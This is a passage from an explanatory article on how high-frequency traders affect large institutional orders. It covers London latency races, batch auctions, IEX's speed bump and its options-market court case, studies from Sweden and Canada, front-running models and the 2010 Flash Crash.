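Aquilina and colleagues estimate that these small sums add up to about £60 million a year in UK shares and $4.8 billion in shares worldwide in 2018, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The global figure applies nine weeks of London data to countries with quite different markets, and it leaves out futures, bonds and currencies. People tend to drop these caveats when they repeat the number. In *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), a ruling about a speed bump, the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit states without qualification that investors lose more than $5 billion a year.

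### Do large orders set off the races?

Message data show who raced but not what triggered the race, and Aquilina and colleagues leave the causes to future research. Their only clue is that in about 14% of races, the best price on the relevant side of the order book had changed in the preceding 100 microseconds. Most of these changes, which preceded 12% of all races, fit a theory in which an execution algorithm itself starts the race.

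In this theory, a fund's algorithm posts a new bid only slightly below the lowest offer. Fast firms decide that the buyer is impatient and has no special information, so they race to sell to it. The fund might be happy with this, since it buys at once for less than the lowest offer. As the theory predicts, these races had fewer cancellations than the average race, and firms outside the top six had posted more of the orders that the racers traded against.

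Nobody knows what fraction of the 537 daily races began with an institution's order. It could be higher or lower than 12%. Somebody other than a large investor could have posted the new bid, and a large order can also start a race from outside the London Stock Exchange's book. If a fund's first child order trades on Chi-X and fast firms then race for the remaining offers in London, the London data show only a race that began while prices were stable. The cancellations that follow split orders in Canada would be just as hard to trace using one exchange's messages.

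In its loose sense, the term "front-running" fits a race better when a child order sets it off, as in Canada. It poorly describes a race that starts with a move in Chicago futures, because there may be no large order to get ahead of.

### Replacing the race with an auction

The economists Budish, Cramton and Shim blame the races on the design of exchanges. An exchange that processes messages one at a time must always put one of them first. If ten equally fast firms see the same news and one of them has an outdated offer on the exchange, that firm will cancel it in time only once in ten tries. Buying faster computers doesn't improve those odds if the other nine firms buy them too.

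Their remedy is the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects orders for a short interval and then trades them all at a single price, where buyers want as many shares as sellers offer. Orders that arrive within the same interval count as simultaneous.

Suppose that an exchange holds an auction every tenth of a second, and that good news makes the invented share worth £5.02 while the market maker is still offering 400 shares at £5.00. The news arrives halfway through the interval, so the market maker has 50,000 microseconds to cancel. If it somehow fails to, three firms that each want all 400 shares have to outbid one another:

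| Firm | Order arrives after the news | Highest price it will pay | Continuous trading | Batch auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 microseconds | £5.00 | Buys 400 at £5.00 | Buys nothing |
| B | 27 microseconds | £5.01 | Buys nothing | Buys nothing |
| C | 900 microseconds | £5.02 | Buys nothing | Buys 400 at £5.02 |

At £5.01, B and C together want 800 shares, so the price has to rise to £5.02. The market maker receives £8 more than it would have from A, and C wins despite being far slower.

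Speed would still matter for news that arrives just before an auction. But if auctions were a tenth of a second apart, a firm 50 microseconds faster than its rivals would make an auction they missed for only about one piece of news in 2,000. Building a faster network would rarely be worthwhile.

In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim also argued from theory that market makers would offer more shares in batch auctions, which should make very short crashes less likely. Batch auctions wouldn't hide a large order, because other traders could see the price rise from one auction to the next, infer that somebody was still buying, and buy ahead of the next child order.

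Waiting a tenth of a second hardly matters to a fund whose order takes an hour. It matters more to a trader who buys shares on one exchange and sells futures on another to offset the risk, because the price of one may move while the trader waits to trade the other. Coordination is also a problem if one exchange holds auctions while the others trade continuously. Its last price may be out of date for most of the interval between auctions, yet routing rules may still require brokers to send orders there.

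### IEX's speed bump

A speed bump is a smaller change because it delays messages but keeps the continuous order book. At IEX, the exchange Katsuyama co-founded, incoming orders pass through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds.

The delay achieves little by itself because IEX also delays market makers' cancellations, so nobody gains an advantage in the race. Budish, Lee and Shim (2019) pointed out in *Will the Market Fix the Market?* that IEX's design at that time protected only certain hidden orders, whose prices IEX adjusted automatically. Displayed offers were as exposed as on any other exchange.

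IEX extended the protection to displayed orders after the SEC approved the change in 2020. Other exchanges' prices reach IEX's software without passing through the coil. When the software predicts from those prices that a quote on IEX is about to become stale, it reprices the quote. According to the Eleventh Circuit, information takes 185 to 341 microseconds to travel between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey. A sniper's order makes a similar journey and then spends another 350 microseconds in the coil, so the stale price has often gone by the time the order arrives.

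This could also hurt the investors IEX set out to help. When a fund's broker buys shares on several exchanges at once, IEX's software may treat the purchases elsewhere as the start of a price rise. If the broker's order for IEX is still in the coil, the offers there may move up before it gets out. A broker that knows to send the IEX order first, as Katsuyama's router did for distant exchanges, can avoid this.

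The best evidence from IEX's share market is how precisely some traders time their orders. About 24% of its trading took place in the 0.007% of the day (less than two seconds of a normal US trading day) when the software was detecting an imminent price change. People trade more when prices are moving, so some clustering is natural, but ordinary investors can't aim at moments this short. The figure is good evidence that sniping was common on IEX, but it doesn't measure how much money the repricing has saved investors.

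The Chicago Stock Exchange proposed a different kind of speed bump that would have delayed orders to trade but not the posting or cancelling of quotes. Market makers could then have cancelled outdated quotes before others traded against them, without help from the exchange's software. Larger exchanges and several high-frequency firms opposed the plan, and the exchange withdrew it before the New York Stock Exchange bought the company.

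### Why exchanges have little reason to change

All 13 US stock exchanges still used the continuous order book in early 2019. Budish and colleagues think this is because the exchanges make more money from selling speed than from trading.

Trading fees are low because shares are identical on every exchange, so an exchange that charges more loses business. The three largest exchange groups charged each side about a hundredth of a cent per share, which implies roughly $200 million a year across the US market. Exchanges can charge more for speed, because a firm that wants to snipe stale quotes on a particular exchange needs that exchange's fastest data feed and space near its matching engine, and can't buy substitutes elsewhere. The three groups earned about $1 billion from data and co-location in 2018. An exchange that ended the races would destroy the demand for speed, its most profitable product.

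Exchanges can't raise these prices without limit, because the fast firms can take their trading elsewhere. In January 2019, after complaining about the fees, several of these firms announced plans for their own exchange, MEMX.

The argument explains the resistance of established exchanges better than the modest success of IEX. In the model, an exchange that eliminated latency arbitrage would win a significant share of trading. IEX had about 3% of the US share market ten years after it opened. This isn't a fair test of the model, because IEX doesn't hold batch auctions and left displayed orders unprotected for its first four years. Still, the protection from fast traders that IEX advertised hasn't attracted a large share of trading.

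### The dispute over IEX Options

In September 2025 the SEC approved IEX's plan to use its delay in a new market for options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. US exchanges list around 11,000 shares and similar securities but about 1.5 million options, and a change in one share's price can make hundreds or thousands of option quotes stale. Market makers on IEX Options can choose to have the software cancel or reprice their quotes when this happens.

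Citadel Securities, which handles about 30% of US options trading and is a large high-frequency trader, asked the Eleventh Circuit to overturn the approval. It objected that the protection is one-sided. The software intervenes when a stale price would cost the market maker money, but lets the trade go ahead when the stale price favours the market maker. The rules also oblige other exchanges to send some orders to IEX if it displays the best price, even though that price may vanish while the order is in the coil. Citadel's lawyer told the judges that the rule favoured "one sophisticated set of market participants", according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026).

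The court rejected the challenge on 29 May 2026. It accepted the SEC's view that market makers who lose less to snipers will offer better prices to everyone. One market maker had told the SEC that it spent at least $10 million a year to reduce such losses, and another said the cost of keeping up had driven it out of the business. The court also noted that the software follows a published formula, which IEX can change only by filing a new rule with the SEC. People therefore control the repricing by setting the formula in advance, and nobody at IEX decides during a race which quotes to save.

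The ruling is weaker support for speed bumps than it may seem, because the judges had to decide only whether the SEC had acted reasonably, and IEX Options hadn't opened yet, so it had no trading data. IEX had originally aimed to open it by the first quarter of 2026, according to Markets Media's *IEX Moves Toward Q1 2026 Launch for Options Exchange*. After the ruling, Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Securities Loses Court Fight Over New IEX Options Venue* (2026) reported that the exchange could launch later in the year.

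The SEC has proposed scrapping the routing rule for shares, which bars trading at a worse price than another exchange displays, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Extends Review Time for IEX Options Trading Launch*. The proposal is open for comment until 17 August 2026. Without the rule, brokers could avoid an exchange whose delay they disliked, and an exchange that wanted to try batch auctions would have one fewer rule to work around.

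## Swedish shares: how fast traders treat an institution's order over minutes and hours

Races like those in London seem to account for only a small part of the cost of a parent order. If fast traders have a larger effect on big investors, it probably builds up over the hours the order takes to execute. To measure it, researchers need to know which child orders belonged to the same investor and which firms were buying and selling at the same time.

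*High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (van Kervel and Menkveld, 2016) uses records of trades by both institutions and high-frequency trading (HFT) firms in the 30 shares in Sweden's main index. Four investors (a pension fund, a sovereign wealth fund and two mutual funds) supplied details of 801,341 child trades between January 2011 and March 2013. The HFT firms' trades were public because the Swedish exchange, Nasdaq OMX, revealed at the end of each day which members had traded with each other. The study adds up the trades of ten large HFT firms, including Citadel, Optiver and Virtu. In March 2014 the exchange made this disclosure voluntary and many HFT firms opted out, so the study would be hard to repeat with recent trades.

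The investors' records didn't show where one parent order ended and the next began, so the researchers treated everything an institution traded in one share on one day as a single order. This gave them 5,910 orders, which averaged $1.94 million and 3.7 hours. In a revised version, van Kervel and Menkveld (2017) also joined orders that continued overnight, which left 5,136 orders averaging $2.2 million.

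### The fast firms change sides

At first, the HFTs traded against the institutions. When a fund was buying, the ten firms together sold about $20,000 more of the share than they bought over the first few hours. But about seven hours into a longer order, they had bought back what they had sold and begun to build a holding. In the revised version, this holding levelled off at around $300,000 after 20 trading hours, or more than two days. When a fund was selling, the firms changed sides sooner and reached a similar position after about 15 hours.

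Few orders lasted long enough for this to happen. About a sixth of the purchases and a tenth of the sales were still running after seven hours.

The HFTs might have been responding to market conditions rather than to the fund. To check, van Kervel and Menkveld paired each order with another period in which the same share had similar volume, returns and volatility but none of the four institutions was trading. In these periods the HFTs again traded against price movements, but they mostly didn't change sides later. Other large investors may have been active in the comparison periods, in which case the true difference would be larger than the measured one.

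The firms don't seem to have recognised big orders at the start, since they also sold to the largest and longest-running buyers in the first hour. The orders they eventually joined had been easy to notice. Before the HFTs changed sides, the institution accounted for 22.7% of trading in the share, compared with 17% for an average order, and its child trades were about 60% larger than usual. Van Kervel and Menkveld suspect that these firms profit from analysing hours of data as well as from winning microsecond races.

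### What "169% higher" means

Van Kervel and Menkveld reported in 2016 that an institution's trading cost was 46% lower when high-frequency traders (HFTs) traded against its order and 169% higher when they traded with it. Each figure is for a change of one standard deviation in the HFTs' net trading during the order, meaning what they bought minus what they sold. A standard deviation measures how far a quantity typically varies from its average, and here it was $235,000 of net trading against the institution or $241,000 with it.

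The average order cost 7.4 basis points, or $740 per million dollars traded. Net HFT trading of $235,000 against the order was associated with a cost 3.4 basis points (46%) lower. Net HFT trading of $241,000 in the same direction as the order was associated with a cost 12.5 basis points (169%) higher. A million-dollar order would cost about $400 in the first case and $1,990 in the second.

An imbalance of $241,000 is about an eighth of the average order. It is small compared with the HFTs' trading in the share, which was about $13 million during an average order in the revised data.

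The 169% increase in cost depends partly on the choice of units. When van Kervel and Menkveld measured cost in dollars, the increase was $3,024, or 106% of the average, and the saving when HFTs traded against the order was no longer statistically significant. In the 2017 version, the increase was $4,480 on an average cost of $4,294. It is therefore safer to say that the cost roughly doubles than that it rises by 169%. The evidence that HFTs raise costs when they join an order is also stronger than the evidence that they lower costs when they trade against it.

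HFT trading, order size and the other factors in the 2016 calculation together explained only about 4% of the wide variation in costs between orders. A fund that paid 30 basis points for one order therefore can't conclude from the cost alone that somebody detected the order.

The figures also don't prove that the HFTs caused the extra cost. As in London, everyone may have been responding to the same news, in which case the order would have been expensive even without the HFTs. The increase in the HFTs' profits equalled 41% of the institutions' extra cost in the 2016 version and 19% in the 2017 version, so most of the money went to other traders.

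### Three theories of the same trades

Van Kervel and Menkveld compared the pattern with three theories. The oldest is inventory management, in which market makers unload positions they don't want to keep. In a 1988 model by Grossman and Miller, market makers charge the fund a little extra for the risk of holding such a position. The price falls back once the fund finishes buying, because its purchases reflected no news about the company.

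Brunnermeier and Pedersen's theory of predatory trading (2005) is about investors who have to trade. Suppose a hedge fund must sell 100,000 shares today to repay a lender, and another trader finds out. The other trader immediately sells 10,000 shares at $49.90, waits while the hedge fund's selling pushes the price down to $49.40, and buys them back for a profit of $5,000. The hedge fund gets less for its shares because the other trader was selling at the same time. The price later recovers because the company's value hasn't changed.

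In *Back-Running*, Yang and Zhu (2020) present a theory in which a large investor trades because its research suggests that a share is mispriced. The back-runner knows nothing about the company, but learns from the investor's early trades that someone has information about it.

| Theory | Why the fund is buying | What fast firms do | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory management | Any reason | Sell to the fund, then buy back | Falls back |
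| Predatory trading | It has to | Buy early, then sell to the fund near the end | Falls back |
| Back-running | It has information | Buy once they have detected the order | Stays up |

### An order detected halfway

Yang and Zhu's theory extends a 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle, in which dealers set the price by a simple rule:

p₁ = p₀ + λ × y₁

Here p₀ is the price before trading, which is the dealers' best estimate of what the share is worth. The net order flow, y₁, is the number of shares everybody together wants to buy minus the number they want to sell. The new price is p₁, and λ (lambda) is how much the price rises for each share of net buying.

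Dealers see only the total, which mixes the orders of informed investors with those of "noise traders", who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the share's value. They choose λ so that the new price is again their best estimate of that value. When one informed investor trades once, λ = σᵥ/(2σᵤ), where σᵥ is the standard deviation of the share's true value around p₀ and σᵤ is the standard deviation of the noise traders' net orders. The price therefore reacts more to orders when informed investors have a larger advantage over dealers, and less when more noise trading hides their orders. If σᵥ is $1 and σᵤ is 10,000 shares, λ is 5 cents per 1,000 shares.

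Suppose a share trades at $50 and a fund's research shows that it is worth $51. The fund buys 5,000 shares in each of two periods, and the noise traders' orders cancel out. In the first period the price rises to $50.25. A back-runner then learns of the fund's purchase and buys 4,000 shares in the second period, alongside the fund's second 5,000.

| | Nobody detects the order | A back-runner buys 4,000 shares |
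|---|---|---|
| Price in the first period | $50.25 | $50.25 |
| Price in the second period | $50.50 | $50.70 |
| Fund pays for 10,000 shares | $503,750 | $504,750 |
| Fund's profit when the price reaches $51 | $6,250 | $5,250 |
| Back-runner's profit | None | $1,200 |

The fund loses $1,000 because somebody noticed the first half of its order. The example keeps λ fixed to simplify the arithmetic. In the full model, the dealers know that back-runners may be present and adjust λ in each period, and the fund also changes its orders.

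### Why the fund adds randomness, and what that costs

Buying less in the first period wouldn't fool a back-runner that sees the fund's order clearly and knows how it trades. If the fund always starts by buying 5,000 shares for every dollar of mispricing, the back-runner can infer from a first order of 5,000 shares that the share is worth $51. If the fund always buys 2,000 shares per dollar, the back-runner can infer the same value from a first order of 2,000 shares.

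The fund can break this link by adding a random number to its first order. Say it tosses a coin to decide whether to add 3,000 shares to the order or subtract 3,000, then makes up the difference in the second period. A back-runner that sees a purchase of 2,000 shares can no longer tell whether the buyer thinks the share is worth $51 and subtracted 3,000 shares, or thinks it is worth $49.80 and added 3,000.

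Randomizing costs the fund money because uneven purchases move the price more than even ones. Even with no back-runner, buying 8,000 shares and then 2,000, or the reverse, costs the fund $504,200, which is $450 more than two equal purchases. If the confused back-runner now buys only 1,000 shares, the fund pays another $250 on average. The total of $700 is still less than the $1,000 the fund lost when it was predictable. The coin toss saves the fund money only because the back-runner buys fewer shares.

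Yang and Zhu found that investors should randomise their orders only if back-runners have fairly accurate information about those orders. The required accuracy falls as the number of back-runners grows, because leaked information then costs the investor more. With ten back-runners, the number of HFTs in the Swedish data, randomising pays even when each back-runner's error is about as large as all the noise trading in the market. When there are many back-runners, better information about orders can reduce their profits, because investors respond by hiding more.

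An execution algorithm can vary the size and timing of its child orders. Yang and Zhu cite Sağlam, who found that client orders cost more when brokers split them into regular sizes or sent them at regular intervals.

The concealment may also hurt other investors, because prices are less accurate while an informed fund holds back. In *Back-Running*, an earlier version with one investor and one back-runner, Yang and Zhu (2016) concluded that back-running makes prices reflect the fund's information later. Van Kervel and Menkveld think prices may become accurate sooner, since more people trade in the right direction. They also worry that funds will do less research in the long run, as in the example from the London study.

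### What happened to Swedish prices afterwards

The price after an order finishes helps to separate predatory trading from back-running. Van Kervel and Menkveld compared the price at the start of each order with the price 24 hours after it ended, excluding market-wide movements. On average, 5.7 basis points of the price movement lasted and 2.8 disappeared. When HFT trading in the institution's direction was one standard deviation higher, the lasting movement was about 15 basis points instead of 6.

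The institutions also behaved like investors with information. On a typical day each traded only a few of the 30 shares, most often just one, whereas a fund investing new money in the whole market would have bought all of them.

Back-running therefore best explains the HFTs' trading in the later hours, and ordinary market making explains the first few. Buying back unwanted positions can't account for the whole change of direction, because the firms' positions went well past zero. Predatory trading fits poorly, since the HFTs joined late and the price didn't fall back. Van Kervel and Menkveld also checked whether the HFTs had taken positions in the hour before each order, and found that they were selling before institutions bought.

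News is harder to rule out. In the 2016 version, the shares' volatility nearly tripled after the HFTs changed sides, as it might after an announcement. The comparison periods had similar volatility on average, but they don't show whether it jumped at the same point.

The results also don't show that predatory trading is rare. Such trading depends on a victim that is forced to sell, such as a hedge fund with large debts, and none of the four institutions was in that position. Yang and Zhu cite a study by Barbon and colleagues in which brokers leaked information about clients' forced sales.

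### A fee on messages in Canada

A change in Canadian fees provides better evidence of cause and effect. On 1 April 2012 the regulator IIROC began charging traders for every message they sent to an exchange, as well as for their trades. The new charges hardly affected large investors, but they affected HFTs more because HFTs send dozens of orders for each trade. Over the next three months, HFTs sent 21% fewer orders and made 15% fewer trades.

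Korajczyk and Murphy (2018), in *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades*, used IIROC's records to study about 1.2 million institutional orders of at least $100,000. They concentrated on 68 HFTs that acted as market makers. After the fee began, the fixed part of an order's cost rose by 3 basis points, probably because the market makers widened the gap between their buying and selling prices to recover the fee. The part that grows with the order's size fell by about 15%. Their estimates imply the following changes:

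| Size of order | Change in cost after the fee |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | 3.0 basis points higher |
| $720,000 (the average) | 1.1 basis points higher |
| $2.1 million | No change |
| $10 million | 1.5 basis points lower |

Only about 7% of the orders were above $2.1 million, but these made up 45% of the value. The fee therefore made most institutional orders more expensive and the largest ones cheaper.

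Other things may have changed in the Canadian market that spring, so Korajczyk and Murphy sorted investors into three groups by how profitable their earlier orders had been. The size-related cost fell by 27.5% for the most successful group and by about 10% for the middle group, with no clear change for the least successful. A general improvement in the market would have helped all three, so this is good evidence that HFTs had been making informed orders more expensive.

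Korajczyk and Murphy also tracked how the main market-making HFT in each share managed its position. When no institution was trading, it reversed 21.6% of a small position within the next 15 minutes. During an institutional order, this rose to 32.4%. An HFT that had sold 1,000 shares would buy back 324 of them instead of 216, competing with the fund that was still buying.

They attribute the extra third to what the HFT had learned from the order. That is a reasonable guess, but a market maker might also hurry because it expects the fund to keep buying from it, whether or not the fund knows anything. Inventory management and back-running both lead the HFT to buy during the fund's order, so they are hard to tell apart while the HFT is only returning its position to zero. However, the Canadian HFTs also tended to trade in the institution's direction whatever position they already held, which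 inventory management doesn't explain.

Past prices and imbalances between buying and selling helped predict when an institution would be trading, and HFTs traded in the predicted direction. The link was about twice as strong for institutions that relied heavily on marketable orders. HFTs in Canada seem to have changed sides sooner than those in Sweden.

### Seconds instead of hours, and slower traders

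Hirschey looked for anticipation over much shorter periods in Nasdaq data, with a method similar to the second-by-second test in London. According to van Kervel and Menkveld, he found that HFTs' marketable orders in one second predicted other traders' marketable orders over the next 30 seconds. Yang and Zhu report that the pattern was stronger when the other traders had less reason to hide their trading. This favours anticipation over a shared reaction to news, which shouldn't depend on how carefully investors disguise their orders. But Hirschey's data didn't identify institutions, so the later orders could have come from anyone outside the HFT group.

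A trader doesn't need to be especially fast to take advantage of a large order over hours. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Putniņš and Barbara (2020) studied the 187 most active short-term trading accounts in Australia, which did about half of all trading. They estimated each account's effect on the cost of institutional orders and used simulations to allow for accounts that would look harmful by chance. One group of accounts added more than ten basis points to the cost of large orders, roughly doubling it, while the other group offset most of this increase.

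The groups didn't differ in speed, and HFTs were no more likely to be harmful than slower algorithms. Accounts that held shares overnight were more likely to be helpful, perhaps because they could stay on the other side of an order until it finished. These results are consistent with the Swedish ones, since van Kervel and Menkveld couldn't see whether hedge funds or banks' own traders were doing the same thing as the HFTs.

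### When a front-runner helps

In some models, a trader who gets ahead of a large order makes it cheaper. Suppose a fund sends a single order to buy 10,000 shares, which would push the price from $50 to $50.50. A fast trader predicts the order, buys 3,000 shares first and sells them when the fund's order arrives. Net buying is then only 7,000 shares, which raises the price by 35 cents instead of 50. The fund gains if the trader's early purchase raised the price by less than 15 cents and loses if the rise was larger.

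Xu and Cheng (2023) show in *Are Large Traders Harmed by Front-running HFTs?* that whether the fast trader helps or harms the fund depends on how much noise trading surrounds the fast trader's early purchase, because dealers react less to a purchase that is probably noise. Suppose the noise orders arriving with the fund's order have a standard deviation of 10,000 shares. If those arriving with the fast trader's purchase have a standard deviation above about 3,900 shares, the fund benefits even if the fast trader knows the fund's order exactly. Below that level, the fund benefits only if the fast trader predicts its order poorly. With a standard deviation of 3,000 shares, for example, the typical prediction error has to be more than about 7,000 shares.

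Under the best conditions, the fast trader buys half as many shares as the fund, and the fund's expected profit doubles. But Xu and Cheng assume that the fast trader always sells back everything it bought, and that competing dealers immediately set accurate prices. They contrast their results with a model by Li, in which dealers adjust slowly, there is no early noise trading, and front-running always harms the large investor.

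The later paper *Trading Large Orders in the Presence of Multiple High-Frequency Anticipatory Traders* (Xu and Cheng, 2024) models a fund that can randomise its orders and faces several fast traders, who may or may not sell back to it. The fund should disguise its orders by randomising unless it faces at most three fast traders and all of them sell back.

The Swedish firms sold first and bought later, the opposite of these helpful front-runners. They may still have bought ahead of individual child orders and sold back moments afterwards, but the institutions' records, accurate only to the second, are too coarse to show whether they did.

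### Who pays

Most of the measured harm falls on informed investors who trade in large amounts. The Swedish HFTs joined the orders that turned out to be best informed, and the Canadian fee helped the most successful investors most. Smaller and less informed investors probably gain from HFTs' presence. Korajczyk and Murphy cite research by Malinova, Park and Riordan, which found that the same fee raised individual investors' trading costs by 0.9 basis points. Warren Buffett made a similar distinction in 2014, when he said that small investors had "never had it so good" but that HFTs had made big orders more expensive.

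Large investors as a group may not lose as much as these results suggest. HFTs may accept losses in the early hours, when they trade against everybody, to find the few long orders worth joining. If so, investors with long orders would subsidize those with short ones. In Canada, HFTs did lose money on average at the start of institutional orders.

Uninformed investors are at risk mainly when they have to trade quickly, and none of these studies measured how much that costs them. An uninformed investor can also announce its order so that nobody mistakes it for an informed one, but doing so invites predatory trading, as large traders on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid know.

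### Front-running, and time to react

The HFTs in Sweden and Canada inferred the orders from market data, so "back-running" describes the later hours better than "front-running". Other traders may have done something closer to the legal offence of front-running. Yang and Zhu cite a study by Di Maggio and colleagues, which found that brokers sometimes told their best clients about informed orders and that those clients profited by trading in the same direction. Van Kervel and Menkveld suggest that back-running may have been easier before electronic trading, when large orders had to pass through people who could tip each other off.

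A fund's trader has far more chance to respond here than in a race between exchanges. In Sweden, the institutions' share of trading fell from 22.7% to 6.9% after the HFTs changed sides. Van Kervel and Menkveld interpret this as investors slowing down because they realised someone had detected them. The share could also have fallen because the orders were nearly finished, and the records don't show whether a person or an algorithm decided to slow down.

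In the 2016 data, an order that took three hours longer cost about $800 less, other things being equal, but a longer order also gives other traders more time to notice it. Putniņš and Barbara suggest that a fund could pause an order when harmful accounts are active. However, the fund would have to recognise those accounts without seeing the account names that the study relied on. The Australian regulator can see the names and uses a similar method to look for manipulation.

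## 6 May 2010: a 75,000-contract sell order in US stock futures

The Swedish institutions usually took hours to complete an order, and fast traders seem, at worst, to have made it more expensive. On 6 May 2010, a US fund manager sold $4.1 billion of stock-index futures in about 20 minutes. The futures price fell more than 5% in under five minutes, and share prices fell with it. By 3:08 p.m. the futures were nearly back to their earlier level. These events became known as the Flash Crash.

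Waddell & Reed, a mutual-fund company in Kansas, was selling E-mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each contract is worth $50 times the index, so a seller gains $500 per contract when the index falls ten points. The company wanted these gains to offset possible losses on the shares it owned.

The E-mini trades only on an exchange in Chicago run by CME Group, so investigators could find every trade in one place. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, investigated the crash together. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* gives 30 September 2010 as the date of their findings, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) has an edited summary.

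### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. Eastern time, the Dow Jones index of US shares was down about 2.5% for the day, and the value of the buy orders waiting in the E-mini order book had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32, Waddell & Reed started an execution algorithm to sell 75,000 contracts. The algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

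HFTs and other intermediaries probably bought the first contracts, and the HFTs built up a net holding of about 3,300. Longer-term investors also bought some, as did arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. The arbitrageurs bought futures in Chicago and sold the same amount of shares in New York, often through SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. Their trades spread the selling from futures to shares.

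Between 2:41 and 2:44, the HFTs sold about 2,000 of their contracts with marketable orders. They were now competing with Waddell & Reed for buyers, and the price fell about 3% in four minutes.

In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, HFTs traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, but added only about 200 to their combined holding because they sold contracts almost as fast as they bought them, largely to one another. This is the "hot potato" trading that Maitrier and colleagues suspect in Tokyo. The price dropped another 1.7% in about 15 seconds, and the remaining bids were for fewer than 1,050 contracts.

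At 2:45:28, the exchange's software halted trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to climb. Waddell & Reed's algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by then. It sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, while the price was rising.

Many individual shares had not yet reached their lowest prices. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 at 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below those securities' 2:40 prices. Most shares were trading normally again by about 3:00.

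### An algorithm that sells more when others trade more

An algorithm set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume sells 9,000 contracts after a minute in which 100,000 change hands. If traders then start passing contracts among themselves and volume doubles to 200,000, the algorithm sells 18,000 in the following minute, even though nobody new wants to hold them. Following volume makes sense when heavy trading means there are many buyers, but in a hot-potato market much of the volume comes from the same few contracts changing hands repeatedly.

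How far this feedback can go depends on how many times each contract changes hands. Let B be the number of contracts that would trade each minute without the algorithm, and m the number of times each contract it sells changes hands within the minute, including the first sale. The volume V in minute t is then

Vₜ = B + 0.09 × m × Vₜ₋₁

If m is below about 11, volume eventually settles at B/(1 − 0.09m). With B at 100,000, this gives:

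| Times each contract changes hands | Volume per minute | Algorithm's sales per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110,000 | 9,900 |
| 5 | 182,000 | 16,400 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 90,000 |

If each contract changes hands 12 times, volume keeps growing until the algorithm has sold everything. The algorithm therefore sells faster when traders pass contracts among themselves a moderate number of times, but its sales keep accelerating only when that number is extreme.

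The real algorithm sold much faster than it would have on a normal day. Over the three previous days, trading averaged 5,900 contracts a minute, and at that pace, selling 75,000 contracts at 9% of volume would have taken well over two hours. But between 2:30 and 3:00 on 6 May, E-mini volume was ten times its average, according to a CFTC staff presentation described by FIA, the futures industry's trade association.

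The feedback seems to have been weaker than the simple arithmetic suggests, though. The regulators' figures imply that about 420,000 contracts traded between 2:41 and 2:44. Nine percent of that is about 38,000, more than the algorithm had sold in total by 2:45, so it must have fallen behind its target just when the feedback should have been strongest.

A possible reason is that many of the algorithm's orders were waiting for buyers and went unfilled. Nanex, a market-data company, argued that the algorithm never sent an order that could trade immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen, who had Waddell & Reed's own trading records, found that about half of the algorithm's orders were limit orders and half were market orders, which trade immediately at whatever price is available.

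### The sixteen busiest accounts

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied which accounts were behind every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. They classified more than 15,000 accounts by how each one traded, because this market has no official categories of trader.

To count as an intermediary, an account had to trade at least ten contracts on one of the three days before the crash. Its net position at the end of the day had to average no more than 5% of what it had traded, and its typical minute-by-minute distance from that final position could be no more than 0.5% of what it had traded. For example, an account that traded 10,000 contracts a day could end the day holding 500, but during the day it typically had to stay within about 50 contracts of that figure.

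The 16 busiest intermediaries formed the HFT group. The other intermediaries, 179 of which traded on 6 May, formed the market-maker group. Accounts that ended a day with a net position of at least 15% of their trading volume counted as fundamental buyers or sellers, the group most likely to contain pension and mutual funds. Kirilenko and colleagues chose the intermediaries by their behaviour before the crash, so an account stayed in its group even if it traded differently on 6 May.

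The intermediaries never held many contracts at once. The HFTs' position peaked at about 4,000, the market makers' at no more than 1,500, and the two groups' combined position at less than 6,000. Even if all of those contracts had come from Waddell & Reed, the intermediaries would have absorbed only about a twelfth of its order, so other buyers had to take the rest.

Kirilenko and colleagues also estimated how each group's position changed, second by second, when the price moved. The estimates below are for a fall of one tick, a quarter of an index point.

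| Group and time | Normally | While the price was crashing |
|---|---|---|
| HFTs, same second | Sell 31 contracts | Sell 33 |
| HFTs, next second | Sell 15 | Sell 12 |
| Market makers, same second | Buy 15 | Buy 1 |
| Market makers, next second | Buy 1 | Sell 11 |

Market makers normally bought when the price fell. During the crash, they bought almost nothing in the same second as a price fall, sold over the next three seconds, and began buying only after about four. Kirilenko and colleagues interpret this as a delay in their usual response. High-frequency traders sold into price falls on ordinary days too, and the differences between their trading on those days and during the crash are not statistically significant.

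The HFTs' behaviour resembles the sniping in London more than traditional market making. They were good at selling at the best bid just before it ran out. On the three earlier days, they accounted for 34% of selling with marketable orders at the best bid, but 55% of the last 100 contracts sold before that bid ran out, and only 15% of such selling at the new, lower price. The pattern was similar on 6 May, though their shares were smaller.

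HFTs could still have done harm even though their trading pattern didn't change. A firm that keeps its position small and sells when the price falls does little damage when a fund wants to sell a few hundred contracts, but it adds to the selling when a fund is selling 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes.

The evidence that HFTs' behaviour didn't change is also limited. The analysis had only 808 seconds of data from the price fall, and the test couldn't reliably detect even a change of almost half in the HFTs' same-second response. During the recovery, some of the estimates changed and HFTs tended to sell as the price rose, but a test of all the estimates together didn't find a clear change from their usual behaviour.

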